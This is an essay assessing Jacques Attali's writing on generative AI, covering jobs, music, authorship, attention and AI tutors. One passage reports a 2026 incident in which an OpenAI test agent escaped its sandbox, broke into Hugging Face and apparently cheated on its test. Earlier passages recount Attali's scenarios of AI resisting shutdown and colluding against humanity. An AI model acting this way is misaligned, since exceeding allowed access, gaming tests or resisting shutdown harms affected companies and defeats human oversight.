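# Jacques Attali on ChatGPT and generative AI since 2023

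## Attali's first response to ChatGPT, March 2023

Jacques Attali is a French economist and essayist who has written newspaper columns about generative AI since March 2023. Born in Algiers in 1943, he advised President François Mitterrand from 1981 to 1991. He was then the first president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, a public bank set up to help the formerly communist countries of Europe, until 1993, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jacques Attali*. He now heads Attali & Associés, a strategy consultancy in Paris. In the *Biography* on his website, he says he has written 86 books, more than 30 of them about the future, and mentions his columns for the financial newspapers Les Echos and Nikkei.

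Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of human work and produces text, images, music or code on request. Earlier machine-learning systems mostly sorted things or made predictions, such as labelling a photograph or estimating the odds of an election result. Generative systems take instructions in ordinary language, so almost anyone can use them. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022, as Monnet and Vos recall in *Le règne de l'IA*. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model for ChatGPT, and Attali tried it out.

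### What he thought in 2017

Attali had expressed calmer views on AI in a 2017 interview with *Campus*, the University of Geneva's magazine, than those he published in March 2023. *La machine reste à des années-lumière du cerveau humain* ("The machine is still light years from the human brain") appeared in issue no. 131, *Sol au nom de la loi* (December 2017). In the standfirst, the editors summarized his view that the risks of AI are real but overestimated, provided that humans can unplug the system at any moment.

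Attali was calm about AI because he thought it was far from matching the human brain. He told the magazine that AI had the computing power of a few thousand neurons, while the brain has a billion, with 10<sup>15</sup> connections between them. (The usual estimate is about 86 billion neurons, so he understated the gap.) He considered winning at the board game Go very different from reproducing human intuition and anticipation. He expected machines to take over repetitive tasks and thought this "rather an opportunity", because people could move to more interesting work. He also worried that talk of dangerous AI would distract from injustice, inequality and climate change, which he considered far more urgent.

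Attali wanted safeguards. He suggested that engineers could build rules of behaviour into machines, such as the three laws that science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Attali also wanted an off switch, since a machine might conclude that serving humanity required destroying nature. He imagined putting such principles into an international charter, enforced by some kind of international police.

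Attali gave the interview around the time of a lecture in Geneva on 17 October 2017, and the lecture was darker. According to Digital Watch's report of the event, *Can we put artificial intelligence at the service of mankind?* (2017), he predicted that AI would one day become conscious and might kill humans to avoid being "killed". He therefore wanted to make sure that machines never acquire a survival instinct. He called Asimov's rules a good basis but not precise enough, and again proposed an international charter, more than five years before he demanded one in 2023.

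### The argument of "ChatGPT 25"

*Chat GPT 25* (Attali, 2023), Attali's response to the new software, appeared in Les Echos on 31 March 2023, and his website carries an English version. The day before, he had asked GPT-4 for the world's three main problems and three main advances in 2050. After an apology for being unable to predict the future, the software listed climate change, epidemics and cybercrime as the problems, and the conquest of space, health, and control of greenhouse gas emissions as the advances. Attali admired how articulate the text was and how fast it came, but he did not ask whether the answer was any good. Any newspaper reader could have drawn up such a safe list, so the test measured only fluency.

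Attali was unimpressed by the current software, saying that such systems "are not yet creative, nor are they really useful". This is hard to reconcile with his own remark that students were already using ChatGPT for lectures, essays and thesis plans. He was fascinated by how fast the software was improving, which he attributed to it constantly learning from everything it does. That explanation is mistaken, because GPT-4 did not learn from its users as they typed. OpenAI had fixed its internal settings at the end of training. The company could use conversations to train later versions, so improvement came in steps, and the company decided when.

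Attali predicts that new versions of ChatGPT will "very soon" be able to replace people in a huge number of tasks. He thinks the most exposed are highly skilled: lawyers, translators, accountants, financial analysts and journalists, followed by consultants, engineers, architects, game designers and software creators. He expects technical progress to "proletarianise" skilled work once again, by which he seems to mean that the skill passes into the machine and the professional becomes a replaceable operator. This is a clear change from 2017, when he expected machines to take the dull tasks and leave people the interesting ones.

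A little later, a version "number 25 perhaps" will let anyone create novels, philosophical essays, music, sculptures, films or software at will. People will also be able to ask software to invent other software, which will create still more creative software. Everyone will have an intellectual and artistic assistant, though the rich will have better ones.

Then the software will start acting on its own initiative. It will write emails in your style from your mailbox, or from that of a company head or political leader, and so give orders, reveal secrets or order embargoes. As such systems multiply, they could cause "indescribable disorder". Worse, artificial intelligences could join forces against particular humans or humanity as a whole. Attali insists that all these dangers are real and much closer than people think.

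Attali does not say how close this is, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong. Les Echos says in its standfirst that people will be able to delegate even the most creative activities "in very few years", but Attali himself writes "one day", and "25" is a figure of speech.

Attali calls for a "truly global charter", to be set up as soon as possible, which would recognise the hopes AI raises and forbid it to harm its "human authors". He presents this as Asimov's proposal of 1942. But Asimov's laws are instructions built into a robot, while states that agreed on a charter would still need engineers who know how to make software obey it. Attali handled this difficulty better in 2017, when he treated the agreement and the engineering as separate jobs in the Campus interview and added enforcement as a third. The column merges these jobs and leaves out the off switch. Asimov's third law also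 requires a robot to protect itself, which is close to the survival instinct that Attali had wanted to keep out of machines. Asimov used the laws as a plot device, and in many of his stories robots follow them and still cause trouble.

Attali then predicts that his own proposal will fail. "Naturally, we will not do this", he writes. He cites genetic engineering, nuclear weapons and taxation as precedents, none of which, in his view, the world has "effectively" brought under common rules. States did agree a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, so his claim depends on the word "effectively". He sees one way out, which is that humanity might finally recognise the urgent need for a planetary rule of law, meaning binding law that applies in every country. He does not say who would write this law or who would make the powerful states obey it.

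### A quarter of jobs, or a quarter of tasks?

The only statistic in the column is that generative AI could "very soon" replace a quarter of all jobs in the United States and Europe. Attali credits "recent studies" but names none. The most likely source is a Goldman Sachs report, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Hatzius, Briggs et al., 2023), which came out five days before the column. It gives the same fraction for the same two regions, but for work tasks rather than jobs.

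The economists used a US database that divides more than 900 occupations into tasks. They judged that generative AI could do 13 of the database's 39 types of work activity, and only up to a difficulty of 4 on a 7-point scale. They assumed that AI could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by hand. For every other occupation, they calculated the share of the workload that AI could do, giving more weight to important and complex tasks. The average across all workers was 25% in the United States and 24% in the euro area.

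The distinction matters because automating the same share of tasks can eliminate different numbers of jobs. If a machine could do a quarter of the work of each of a firm's four translators, the firm might dismiss one and divide the remaining work among the other three, or it might keep all four and translate more.

Hatzius and colleagues assumed that AI would probably replace a job if it could do at least half of the tasks, and would assist the worker if it could do between 10% and 49%. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of US employment, complement 63% and leave 30% unaffected. Attali's figure is more than three times their 7%. Neither figure is a measurement. Hatzius and colleagues chose the 50% threshold "for illustration", and a lower one would give a higher number. Their estimate of the share of work open to automation also ranged from about 15% to 35%, depending on how capable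 AI became. But their report gives no basis for "very soon". They called the timing of any productivity boom hard to predict, and they expected new occupations to offset many losses, as in the past.

Some press coverage had already turned the figure for tasks into one for jobs. On 29 March, the day the pause letter made news, Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* (2023) gave it as "a quarter of current jobs", while SiliconANGLE's *Goldman Sachs report says AI could put 300 million jobs at risk* (2023) still referred to a quarter of all "work". Attali may have picked up the mistake from the press or made it himself.

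His list of threatened professions holds up better, though it is incomplete. Goldman's economists thought AI could do 44% of legal work, 37% of architecture and engineering, and 35% of business and financial operations. Office and administrative support was the most exposed group, at 46%, but Attali's column doesn't mention clerks. He was struck by what the machine might do to people like his readers, who are better paid than clerks.

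### Would machines join forces?

The column's gravest claim, about AI systems uniting against humanity, takes up a single sentence, and Attali doesn't explain how it would happen. The systems would need a reason to act against people, a way to coordinate, and a reason to side with each other rather than with the people who run them. He describes only a means of attack, the hijacked mailbox. In 2017 he had described a machine that fights to avoid being switched off and one that pursues a good goal by a disastrous route, and he could have used either to argue for the claim.

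Some researchers think fears of this kind are fanciful. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a science-fiction term. Cerf had asked him about Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of a threat to humanity's existence. Cerf later asked about similar warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Jordan, Hinton believes that we know how the brain works and can rebuild it in silicon, then copy it without limit and pool what the copies learn until the system far outstrips us. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. He is milder about Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher who warns of catastrophe, because Bengio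 works directly on safety.

Jordan's objection addresses only part of Attali's claim. Attali never mentions superintelligence, and many fairly ordinary programs with access to the right accounts could do much of the damage he describes. Much of what Jordan says in the interview also concerns the motives of the people raising the alarm, which have no bearing on whether they are right. Experts remain split. After a workshop in July 2025, Newman, Khan and colleagues reported in *When AI Builds AI* that some observers expect AI to automate AI research and weaken human control, while others see it as one more software tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

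An incident in July 2026 gave the dispute a concrete example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. The agent broke out of its closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* added that many agents had organised themselves into a "swarm".

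The agents had not turned on humanity, though. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. He thinks the agent cheated on its test. Jordan mainly blames bad engineering, and accuses OpenAI of letting the agents do whatever they wanted. Both are probably right that nothing rebelled, but this suggests that a badly confined goal is enough to make AI systems cooperate in doing harm, even without hostility. That is much closer to Attali's 2017 example of the machine that ruins nature in order to serve us than to the coalition he imagined in 2023.

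### His forecasts in late 2026

Attali's most accurate prediction was about software that writes software. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These are the companies' own counts, and Anthropic admits that lines of code are a crude measure, but AI's share is almost certainly rising.

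He also predicted that software would invent software that would go on to invent more. This forecast has come partly true. In April 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could reach. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. Humans still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic writes that AI cannot yet design and build its successor without human help.

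Creation on demand had begun before Attali wrote, though he placed it in the distant future, with something like a version 25. The Goldman Sachs report of that same week lists original images, graphics, video and working code among the things generative AI could produce, and his readers could already have tried a rough form of it. He was right that quality would rise and that everyone would have access.

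Attali was right in substance about AI taking initiative. His example, a forged email from a leader's account, now looks modest next to an agent that breaks into another company unprompted. These systems can also work alone for much longer. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and two years later its best model could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

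The fate of the professions is harder to judge, and the evidence from programming does not fit Attali's account well so far. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools, using records of 300 million work events. Both the simpler assistants and the agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, review held up the work because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. The programmers in these firms look more like overworked code reviewers than Attali's proletarians. His account would become more plausible if AI took over the checking as well.

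That leaves the charter. Attali predicted that the world would not adopt it, and as of December 2026 the world has not.

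## Music, authorship and truth

About two weeks after "ChatGPT 25", Attali went from writing about lawyers and accountants to writing about the music business. He has treated music as a guide to the future since the 1970s, and most of his writing on AI and culture is based on that idea.

### The theory in "Noise"

In *Bruits* (*Noise* in English), Attali (1977) called the musician "prophetic". In his view, musicians announce the great changes in a society's economy, politics and ideas, because sounds that count as noise by the standards of the dominant style create future styles and social orders. He made the same case in a 2014 lecture on "Music as a Predictive Social Science", according to Harvard Magazine's *At Harvard, economist Jacques Attali discusses music and political economy*.

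In a later column on music and AI, Attali argues that music changes first because it "can explore the realm of possibilities more quickly" than other sectors, which are slowed by their material components. A composer who wants people to play together in a new way needs only willing players, while a manufacturer needs new machines and buildings. So, he argues, one could have deduced the market economy from the concert hall, the industrial age from the symphony orchestra, and the consumer society from the gramophone. He adds that atonal music foreshadowed the disasters of the twentieth century, and online music foreshadowed the virtual economy.

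Attali's musical examples do resemble the social changes he pairs them with. A concert hall sells tickets to strangers, whereas princes used to pay the musicians, and an orchestra, like a factory, divides work among dozens of specialists under one director. But he chose these examples with hindsight, starting from a well-known social change and finding something in music that looks like it. He doesn't list musical novelties that no social change followed, and he never says how long the change can take to arrive, so it is hard to see what evidence could count against his theory.

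The order of events is shaky too. Investors were trading shares in Amsterdam in 1602, seventy years before London had its first paid public concerts. Amazon opened its online bookshop in 1995, four years before the file-sharing service Napster made online music a mass habit. The gramophone was itself a consumer product, so it looks more like an early part of the consumer society than a warning of it. Atonal music, which abandons traditional keys, at least has the right date, since Arnold Schoenberg was writing it before the First World War. But it is a strange example of musical prophecy for Attali to choose, because he has called it a dead end and an attempt at "musical terrorism" (quoted in Lebrecht, 2016, *‘Atonal music is a form of musical terrorism’*).

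Attali sometimes reverses the order himself, putting economic change before music. In an article that the Taipei Times (2025) printed on 30 November, he writes that the Industrial Revolution opened much larger markets for music.

Attali's best evidence is a forecast from *Noise*. He predicted a "crisis of proliferation" in which recorded music would lose its value, according to *Crisis of Proliferation*, a programme description reposted by dmf (2015). Sales fell sharply around the turn of the century, and the musician Sam York, in *Meeting Music's Nostradamus*, credits him with seeing the decline decades ahead. The prediction was impressive, but it was about the music business and doesn't show that music can predict anything else.

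Generative AI is hard to fit to the theory because it affected text before music. The Centre national de la musique's *AI in the Music Industry* (2025) dates the shock to music professionals from the launch of the song generator Suno in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT. In his March 2023 column, Attali himself expected AI to affect lawyers and translators first and musical works later. He could reply that AI music is older than Suno. Users of the start-up Boomy had made more than 12 million songs since 2019, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Analysts are starting to believe that AI may be an existential threat*. But the theory can't be proved wrong if he can choose whichever date suits it.

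Attali's mechanism, that industries with little material to slow them down change first, may be sounder than his theory. It implies that writing should change at least as early as music, since text involves even less material. That is roughly what happened, which would make music one early case among several.

### Universal Music in April 2023

Attali's first column on AI and the music industry dates from about mid-April 2023. He writes that Universal Music, the largest record company, had lost 2 billion in market value in a single recent trading session (he gives no currency) and had reportedly asked streaming services to keep AI companies away from its catalogue. The bank BNP Paribas Exane had downgraded Universal's shares on 5 April. The Financial Times revealed Universal's request to the streaming services the following week, according to The Fader's *Universal Music Group is targeting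 AI-generated music on streaming platforms* (2023).

Attali says the shares fell because analysts expected AI music to replace the companies' catalogues, which would "lose all value". The bank's analyst, William Packer, was much more measured. According to Music Business Worldwide, AI stood out among his reasons, but he also doubted how much TikTok would pay and thought Universal had already had the biggest benefit from higher subscription prices. He cut his target price by 24%, but in a note quoted in Advanced Television's *UMG* (2023), he still considered Universal "likely to remain a long-term winner" from digitalisation. Only two of the 15 analysts who had rated the shares over the previous year were negative.

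Attali calls the development of AI-generated music "irresistible" because software can already make it and people already listen to it. He points to Endel, a Berlin company whose software generates background sound for sleep or concentration, and to "functional music" in general, including whale song and white noise. He says functional music has more than 10 billion listeners a month, but he presumably means plays, since that figure exceeds the world's population. He finds it hard to imagine anyone could stop a "musical ChatGPT" from offering new works inspired by the great composers.

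Universal soon gave Attali's view some support. Laurent (2023), in *AI Gets a Key to Spotify’s Songwriting Fortress*, reports that on 23 May 2023 the company announced a partnership that let Endel's software make soundscapes from its existing albums. Universal did not resist AI for long, but it chose the partner and negotiated the terms. AI music may therefore be irresistible without music owners losing control of their catalogues. But Universal's shares had fallen to €15 by March 2026, which Torregano (2026), in *UMG*, attributes partly to AI and partly to slower streaming growth and a postponed second stock market listing.

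### From composers to serfs

The later column, in which Attali sets out his theory, probably dates from the second half of 2023. He writes that an AI copy of the Belgian singer Angèle had "very recently" drawn tens of millions of views. The Juris Fashion's *Is AI the Future of Music?* (2023) dates that song to the summer and gives it just over 6 million views on YouTube.

Attali is both excited and worried about generative AI in music. He thinks every listener can become a composer, as he says he foresaw in *Noise*. He refuses to call the results plagiarism, because he believes novelty always consists of connecting two things that nobody had connected before. He predicts that the lines between producer and consumer and between artist and copyist will disappear.

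Attali expects musicians' rights over the works used to train AI to weaken and perhaps disappear. He says that imitating a famous singer's voice does not infringe copyright. This is broadly right, but he omits other protections, such as the right of publicity in many US states, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. He thinks tracing which works inspired an AI song would be very difficult, but not impossible "if one wanted to".

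With so much music on offer, Attali thinks the platforms will concentrate on artists people already know, or have famous chefs and athletes perform AI compositions. He predicts that "visibility alone will define value." This was largely true already. About 200,000 of Spotify's 9 million artists earned 95% of its royalties in 2022, and some 38 million tracks on streaming services did not get a single play that year, according to Music Business Worldwide.

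Attali was more pessimistic in his November 2025 article, which also appeared on Khabarhub as *Serf Music and Its Alternatives*. He describes musicians as having served a succession of masters, first the feudal lord, then the bourgeois who bought tickets, then the record company. He says they now risk becoming "mere employees of the algorithm, if not its slaves", because the platforms can use the existing catalogue to produce music without composers. He thinks European transparency rules, watermarks and automatic micro-royalties will probably prove "illusory". He expects the same of the payments Spotify has promised under its agreement with three major record companies, which he calls too small without giving a calculation.

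Attali proposes that artists become entrepreneurs, using AI to arrange, produce and market their work without a record company, and that they rely on live concerts, which he thinks nothing can replace. He thinks listeners, who might otherwise passively accept what an algorithm picks for them, can become co-composers by choosing the style, instruments and singers. He also wants schools to develop creativity.

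Under Attali's plan, an artist who owns her tools but finds her audience through Spotify would still depend on Spotify's algorithm. In the version on his website, he concedes that artists will need the platforms for distribution, visibility and income "for some time to come", but he dropped this from the syndicated article. Concerts help musicians who already have fans, but he predicted in 2023 that new talents would struggle to find any. It is also unclear whom listeners will pay if they compose their own songs.

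### Are people listening?

Attali takes his figures from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. It expected AI music to account for perhaps 20% of streaming platforms' revenues by 2028, and music creators' income to fall by about 24%.

The French streaming service Deezer has run a tool to detect AI-generated music since early 2025. It was receiving 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and 60,000 by January 2026, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that these tracks passed half of all daily uploads in July 2026.

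Listening has not kept pace with uploads. Fully AI-generated tracks made up 1–3% of streams in January and still did in October, when nearly 90,000 were arriving every day, according to Song Tae-seop's 2026 report for the Korean site Wikitree. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of these tracks fraudulent in 2025, against 8% across its whole catalogue. If that proportion still holds, genuine streams of fully AI-generated music are below half a percent of the total, still far from CISAC's 20%.

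Deezer is partly responsible for the low figure, because it has kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Other services may restrict AI music less. Deezer also counts only tracks that are entirely AI-generated. But its policy is a problem for Attali's picture of the algorithm as master, because the company decided what the algorithm would recommend and chose to favour human musicians.

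### Art, freedom and originality

On 20 October 2017, Attali wrote in the *Journal des Arts* that AI would not replace human artists, because the brain is too complex, and that it would at most anticipate trends in the art market (summarised in Simon, 2018, *Jacques Attali, Editoriaux du Journal des Arts, 2017-2018*). About a year later, in "Artificial emotions", he accepted that even experts could mistake an algorithm's work for an artist's. He was untroubled and saw "nothing new under the sun", since he thought art had always followed hidden laws and drawn on science.

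Attali worried more in an undated post on art and freedom, probably from around early 2019 judging by its number on his website. He imagines software that predicts which works will move each of us and eventually makes them without an artist. People could still ignore its advice, but at their own risk, and perhaps without society's protection. He expects some people to smash the machines, some to look for scapegoats, and others to prefer a human dictator to "being the slaves of a software". He expects a last group to turn the technology into an instrument of freedom, and he looks to art for signs that this is possible.

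In 2019, Attali feared that listeners would lose the freedom to be surprised. By 2025, he feared mainly for musicians' income and independence. He proposed nearly the same remedy both times, which was for people to take control of the tools before someone else used the tools on them.

François Pachet, whom ESMH's *European AI music* (2025) describes as a former director of Spotify's research lab, is less sympathetic to artists. In *Ode to singularity*, he disputes that AI steals from unique human creations. He says that it learns the patterns that works share, rather than the works themselves. If it were trained only on one book by Pascal, one play by Shakespeare, one song by Georges Brassens and a few other works with nothing in common, he argues, it would learn very little. He thinks AI does well at music because so much music repeats itself, and writes that "we are copying ourselves".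 He considers it futile for musicians to withdraw their work from training data, because thousands of other songs contain the same patterns, and says they should instead make something too original to predict.

Pachet and Attali both expect legal protection to fail, and Attali's idea of novelty as a link between existing things is close to Pachet's. But Pachet pushes his argument too far. His thought experiment proves little, since a handful of texts is too few to train a good model, however similar they are. He also says that AI does not preserve a singer's voice, but AI reproduced the voices of Drake and The Weeknd in "Heart on My Sleeve", one of Attali's examples, which millions of people played. The song's lyrics were reportedly human, according to Bird & Bird's *Hand built by robots ai generated music is on the rise*. A musician can also lose work to software that has copied nothing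 from her.

### Hidden authors

By spring 2026 Attali took mistaken authorship more seriously. In a column on robots, he states that AI-generated novels, none of which he identifies, appear under human names "with great success" and that neither readers nor critics detect the deception.

In the best-known case that spring, Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* after The New York Times presented evidence that AI had generated much of it. Ballard denied using AI and said that an editor of the first, self-published edition might have done so, according to Holistic News' *What We Lose When a Machine Writes the Novel*. If the evidence is right, the book got past a major publisher, but people eventually noticed. The University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) also mentions Coral Hart, a romance author who boasted of using AI to produce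 200 books under 21 pen names.

Such books are common. Researchers at Stony Brook University found that AI had substantially written 20% of more than 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, according to FutureParty's *Shy Girl Novel Is Pulled From Publishing*. This finding doesn't show that any of them succeeded. *Hypnocracy*, a work of philosophy by the invented thinker Jianwei Xun, is a closer match for Attali's claim. It had French and Spanish translations within months, as a commenter notes in Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* (2025), and its real author, Andrea Colamedici, had used AI. So Attali is right that AI books sell under human names, but nobody has documented a great success that remains undetected, and such a book would be hard to document.

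Attali's claims about music are better supported. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 74% of streaming users did not think they had fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, while Deezer's own data suggest that 57% do. The figures come from different groups, but many listeners are clearly mistaken about what is in their playlists.

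Attali says less about the reverse deception, putting a real writer's name on a machine's text. In March 2023 he remarked that someone could pass off an AI imitation as an author's lost work. The OECD's *AI-Generated Book Falsely Attributed to French Author Sold Online* (2026) records that in June 2026 an online seller offered an AI-generated book under a living French author's name.

### Gaspard Koenig and the loss of sources

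Attali says little about truth in the wider sense. He warns in the second 2023 column that illusion could take precedence over action, and in 2026 he mentions in passing that new technologies are "severing our connection to reality". No column of his devoted to deepfakes or AI disinformation was found. This may be because he approaches AI through music. A song can have a false author but rarely makes factual claims, so someone who starts from music will tend to ask who made a work and who gets paid for it.

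The French philosopher Gaspard Koenig thought the real threat from AI was "the disintegration of the idea of truth". Writing in Les Echos in spring 2023, soon after Attali's first column there, he dismissed the fear of a superintelligence that destroys life. Drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, he argued that humans can give meaning to things and make decisions because they have bodies, and that a machine without purposes could want neither good nor evil.

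Koenig argued that ChatGPT's output could be neither proved nor refuted, because nobody could retrace how it had reached an answer. It could list sources on request, but these were probable sources rather than the ones it had actually used. When he asked it who Gaspard Koenig was, the reply was "constantly approximate" rather than entirely false. He found this more dangerous than a plain error because there was nothing definite to correct. He feared that people would end up with no shared knowledge.

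He exaggerated when he said that nobody could refute the output, since a wrong date of birth can be shown to be wrong however the software arrived at it. Chatbots now often link to web pages, so readers can check a claim even if they can't see how the model produced it. Even so, leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of cases in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard figures cited in *How AI is affecting quality of factual information* (Warin, 2025). NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tests chatbots on falsehoods already in circulation, so this is not their error rate on ordinary questions. It does measure the danger Koenig had in mind, that a false story gains credibility when a machine repeats it fluently.

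## Attention, education, robots and human autonomy

Attali came closest to addressing AI and truth in a spring 2026 essay on attention, where he writes, in a single sentence, that generative AI blurs the line between authentic and synthetic information. He worries more that people may lose the ability to choose what they think about. In two columns on robots from the same year, he extends this worry to work and leisure.

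### Reflex and deliberate attention

Attali's essay *Taking the Battle for Human Attention Seriously*, published on 30 March 2026 (Social Europe, 2026), starts from a common distinction in psychology between reflex attention, which is a fast, involuntary response to a stimulus such as a threat or a novelty, and deliberate attention, which is slower and which a person directs, for example to follow an argument. Another version on his website adds a third state, "mental idleness", in which someone ignores all incoming signals and is free to be bored, meditate or create. He thinks rulers have always tried to stamp it out, because nothing is more dangerous to them than subjects with time to think.

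Attali uses neuroscience to explain why reflex attention is winning. The amygdala, which detects threats, responds instantly, so frightening content spreads faster than neutral content. Reward circuits driven by dopamine encourage people to keep checking their phones, which is why notifications and endless scrolling work. The prefrontal cortex, which he calls the seat of judgment, needs long stretches without interruption, and phones and feeds break these up. Attention is therefore much easier to hijack than to sustain. Social media companies want people to stay as long as possible, so they favour whatever shocks, entertains or outrages.

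This explains why a company would aim at reflex attention, but it does not show whether people have become worse at deliberate attention. Attali describes a "gradual shift" towards reactive thinking but offers no measurement of it. He also accepts that orators, priests and the organisers of Roman games captured attention long ago. He considers the precision of the methods new, but gives no evidence of how much difference it makes.

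Attali's only legal evidence is a US civil verdict in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately addicting young users and so causing mental health problems. He calls it "probably just an early skirmish" in a long war. The verdict supports what he says about the companies' intentions, but it has less bearing on his larger claim that the loss of deliberate attention threatens democracy, because the case was about harm to the young.

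Nearly all of the essay is about social media, and only one of the 17 paragraphs in the Social Europe version deals directly with generative AI. In that paragraph, Attali argues that AI makes it cheap to produce text, images and video tailored to each person's psychological profile, which makes manipulation faster and more precise. In the next, he complains that technologies meant to save mental effort interrupt people more often instead.

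In this account, AI supplies existing platforms with more enticing content. Attali leaves out chatbots, which people use differently. Someone who opens ChatGPT usually has a question in mind, so nothing has hijacked their attention. The danger is that they let it do their thinking as well as their typing. A student can do that calmly and with full concentration, so Attali's distinction between reflex and deliberate attention doesn't capture the problem.

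Attali imagines three futures for the next decade. In the first, everyone ends up in a personal information bubble and people no longer share a common reality. In the second, regulation stabilises the system, but companies still profit from capturing attention. In the third, institutions redesign how they handle information, and people use AI to protect attention. On his website he describes only a worst case, a "totalitarianism of attention" in which people become passive spectators and power goes to American companies and Chinese dictators.

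Attali's proposals are thin. He wants societies to govern attention as a "strategic asset", and schools, universities and businesses to help everyone develop a critical mind, but he suggests no law, curriculum or design rule. He also doesn't address the problem that, if attention is a collective resource, somebody has to decide what deserves it. He describes China as tightly controlling what its citizens attend to, and the Chinese government could easily call that managing a strategic asset. Attali needs to explain how his version would differ.

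### Schools and AI tutors

Attali's interest in education is older than ChatGPT. He published a history of it, *Histoires et avenirs de l'éducation*, in 2022. Fréquence Protestante's introduction to an interview with him about the book mentioned the threat of a "barbarism" made of ignorance and poorly assimilated technology. In an English excerpt, *The History and Future of Education*, he recalls that his teachers had only textbooks and exercise books, and that they shared a passion for passing on knowledge.

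In a column on French school reform, probably from December 2023, Attali called for a ban on screens until the age of three, "if not 4", so that children could make the best use of them afterwards. He wanted a "hybrid school" that would include what children learn from their families, podcasts, social networks and video games. He also praised Revyze, a small French company described in his list of sources as "the TikTok of education". This fits badly with the 2026 essay, which presents social networks as the main threat to deliberate attention. Perhaps he thinks older children can cope, or that good content makes up for the format, but he doesn't say. The column doesn't mention AI, although ChatGPT had come out a year earlier.

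In an undated talk at a French business school, Attali warned that screen addiction threatens young people's attention span, learning and development, and that billions of them may never get a good education, according to HEC Paris' *Jacques Attali : The 3 Major Threats of The Next 50 Years*. He wants education to become personalised and continue throughout people's lives.

In his spring 2026 column on robots, Attali writes that AI tutors that adapt their pace, style and difficulty to each student have already outperformed traditional teaching "in certain learning areas, according to several controlled studies", though he doesn't name the studies.

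*Cerveaux affamés*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, cites a 2025 experiment at Harvard in which students with an AI tutor made twice as much progress as students taught in class. It adds that such results come from tightly controlled conditions and from systems built for teaching.

The wider evidence is mixed. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on a collection of 1,686 papers for the November 2026 edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (primary and secondary school). Only 52 met their standard for showing cause and effect, and 42 of those were about tools for students, mostly at universities.

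Several teams found that students learned more with AI, including "Socratic" tutors that guide them with questions. Heldreth and colleagues gave some US high school students an interactive AI tool and others a digital textbook. The students with the AI tool did better both immediately and several days later. But other teams found that AI tutors and hint systems did no better than ordinary written materials or standard online exercises. Oreopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant overall gain on a delayed test in US schools. Nobody has yet shown that gains last long.

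Attali compares AI with "traditional teaching", which suggests a teacher in a classroom. AI can more easily outperform a textbook or a practice website. Students often enjoy learning with AI more, even when they don't learn more from it. Walker and colleagues, for example, report two studies that compared AI feedback directly with feedback from educators. Students learned about equally from both, though they found the AI's comments clearer and more motivating.

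Attali's sentence is true as worded, because he refers only to "certain areas" and "several studies". But he leaves out the studies in which AI tutors made no difference, so readers would get too favorable an impression. The findings "aren't clear-cut", according to Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026).

Attali had less evidence available when he wrote. In the March 2026 edition, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) had found only 20 strong studies, none of them about students in American schools. AI improved students' work while they had access to it, but the effects were mixed once they had to work without it. Summaries of the research were more favourable. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of papers that pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 were positive, but the auditors found serious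 flaws in them.

The Stanford review also contains better evidence for Attali's fears about autonomy than his own essay does. Barcaui found that Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Chen and colleagues studied Canadian beginner programmers who had AI write complete programs for them. The programs were good, but the students had little idea how they worked. Contractor and Reyes found that US college students who mainly used AI to draft essays produced better ones but lost the advantage when they next wrote without it.

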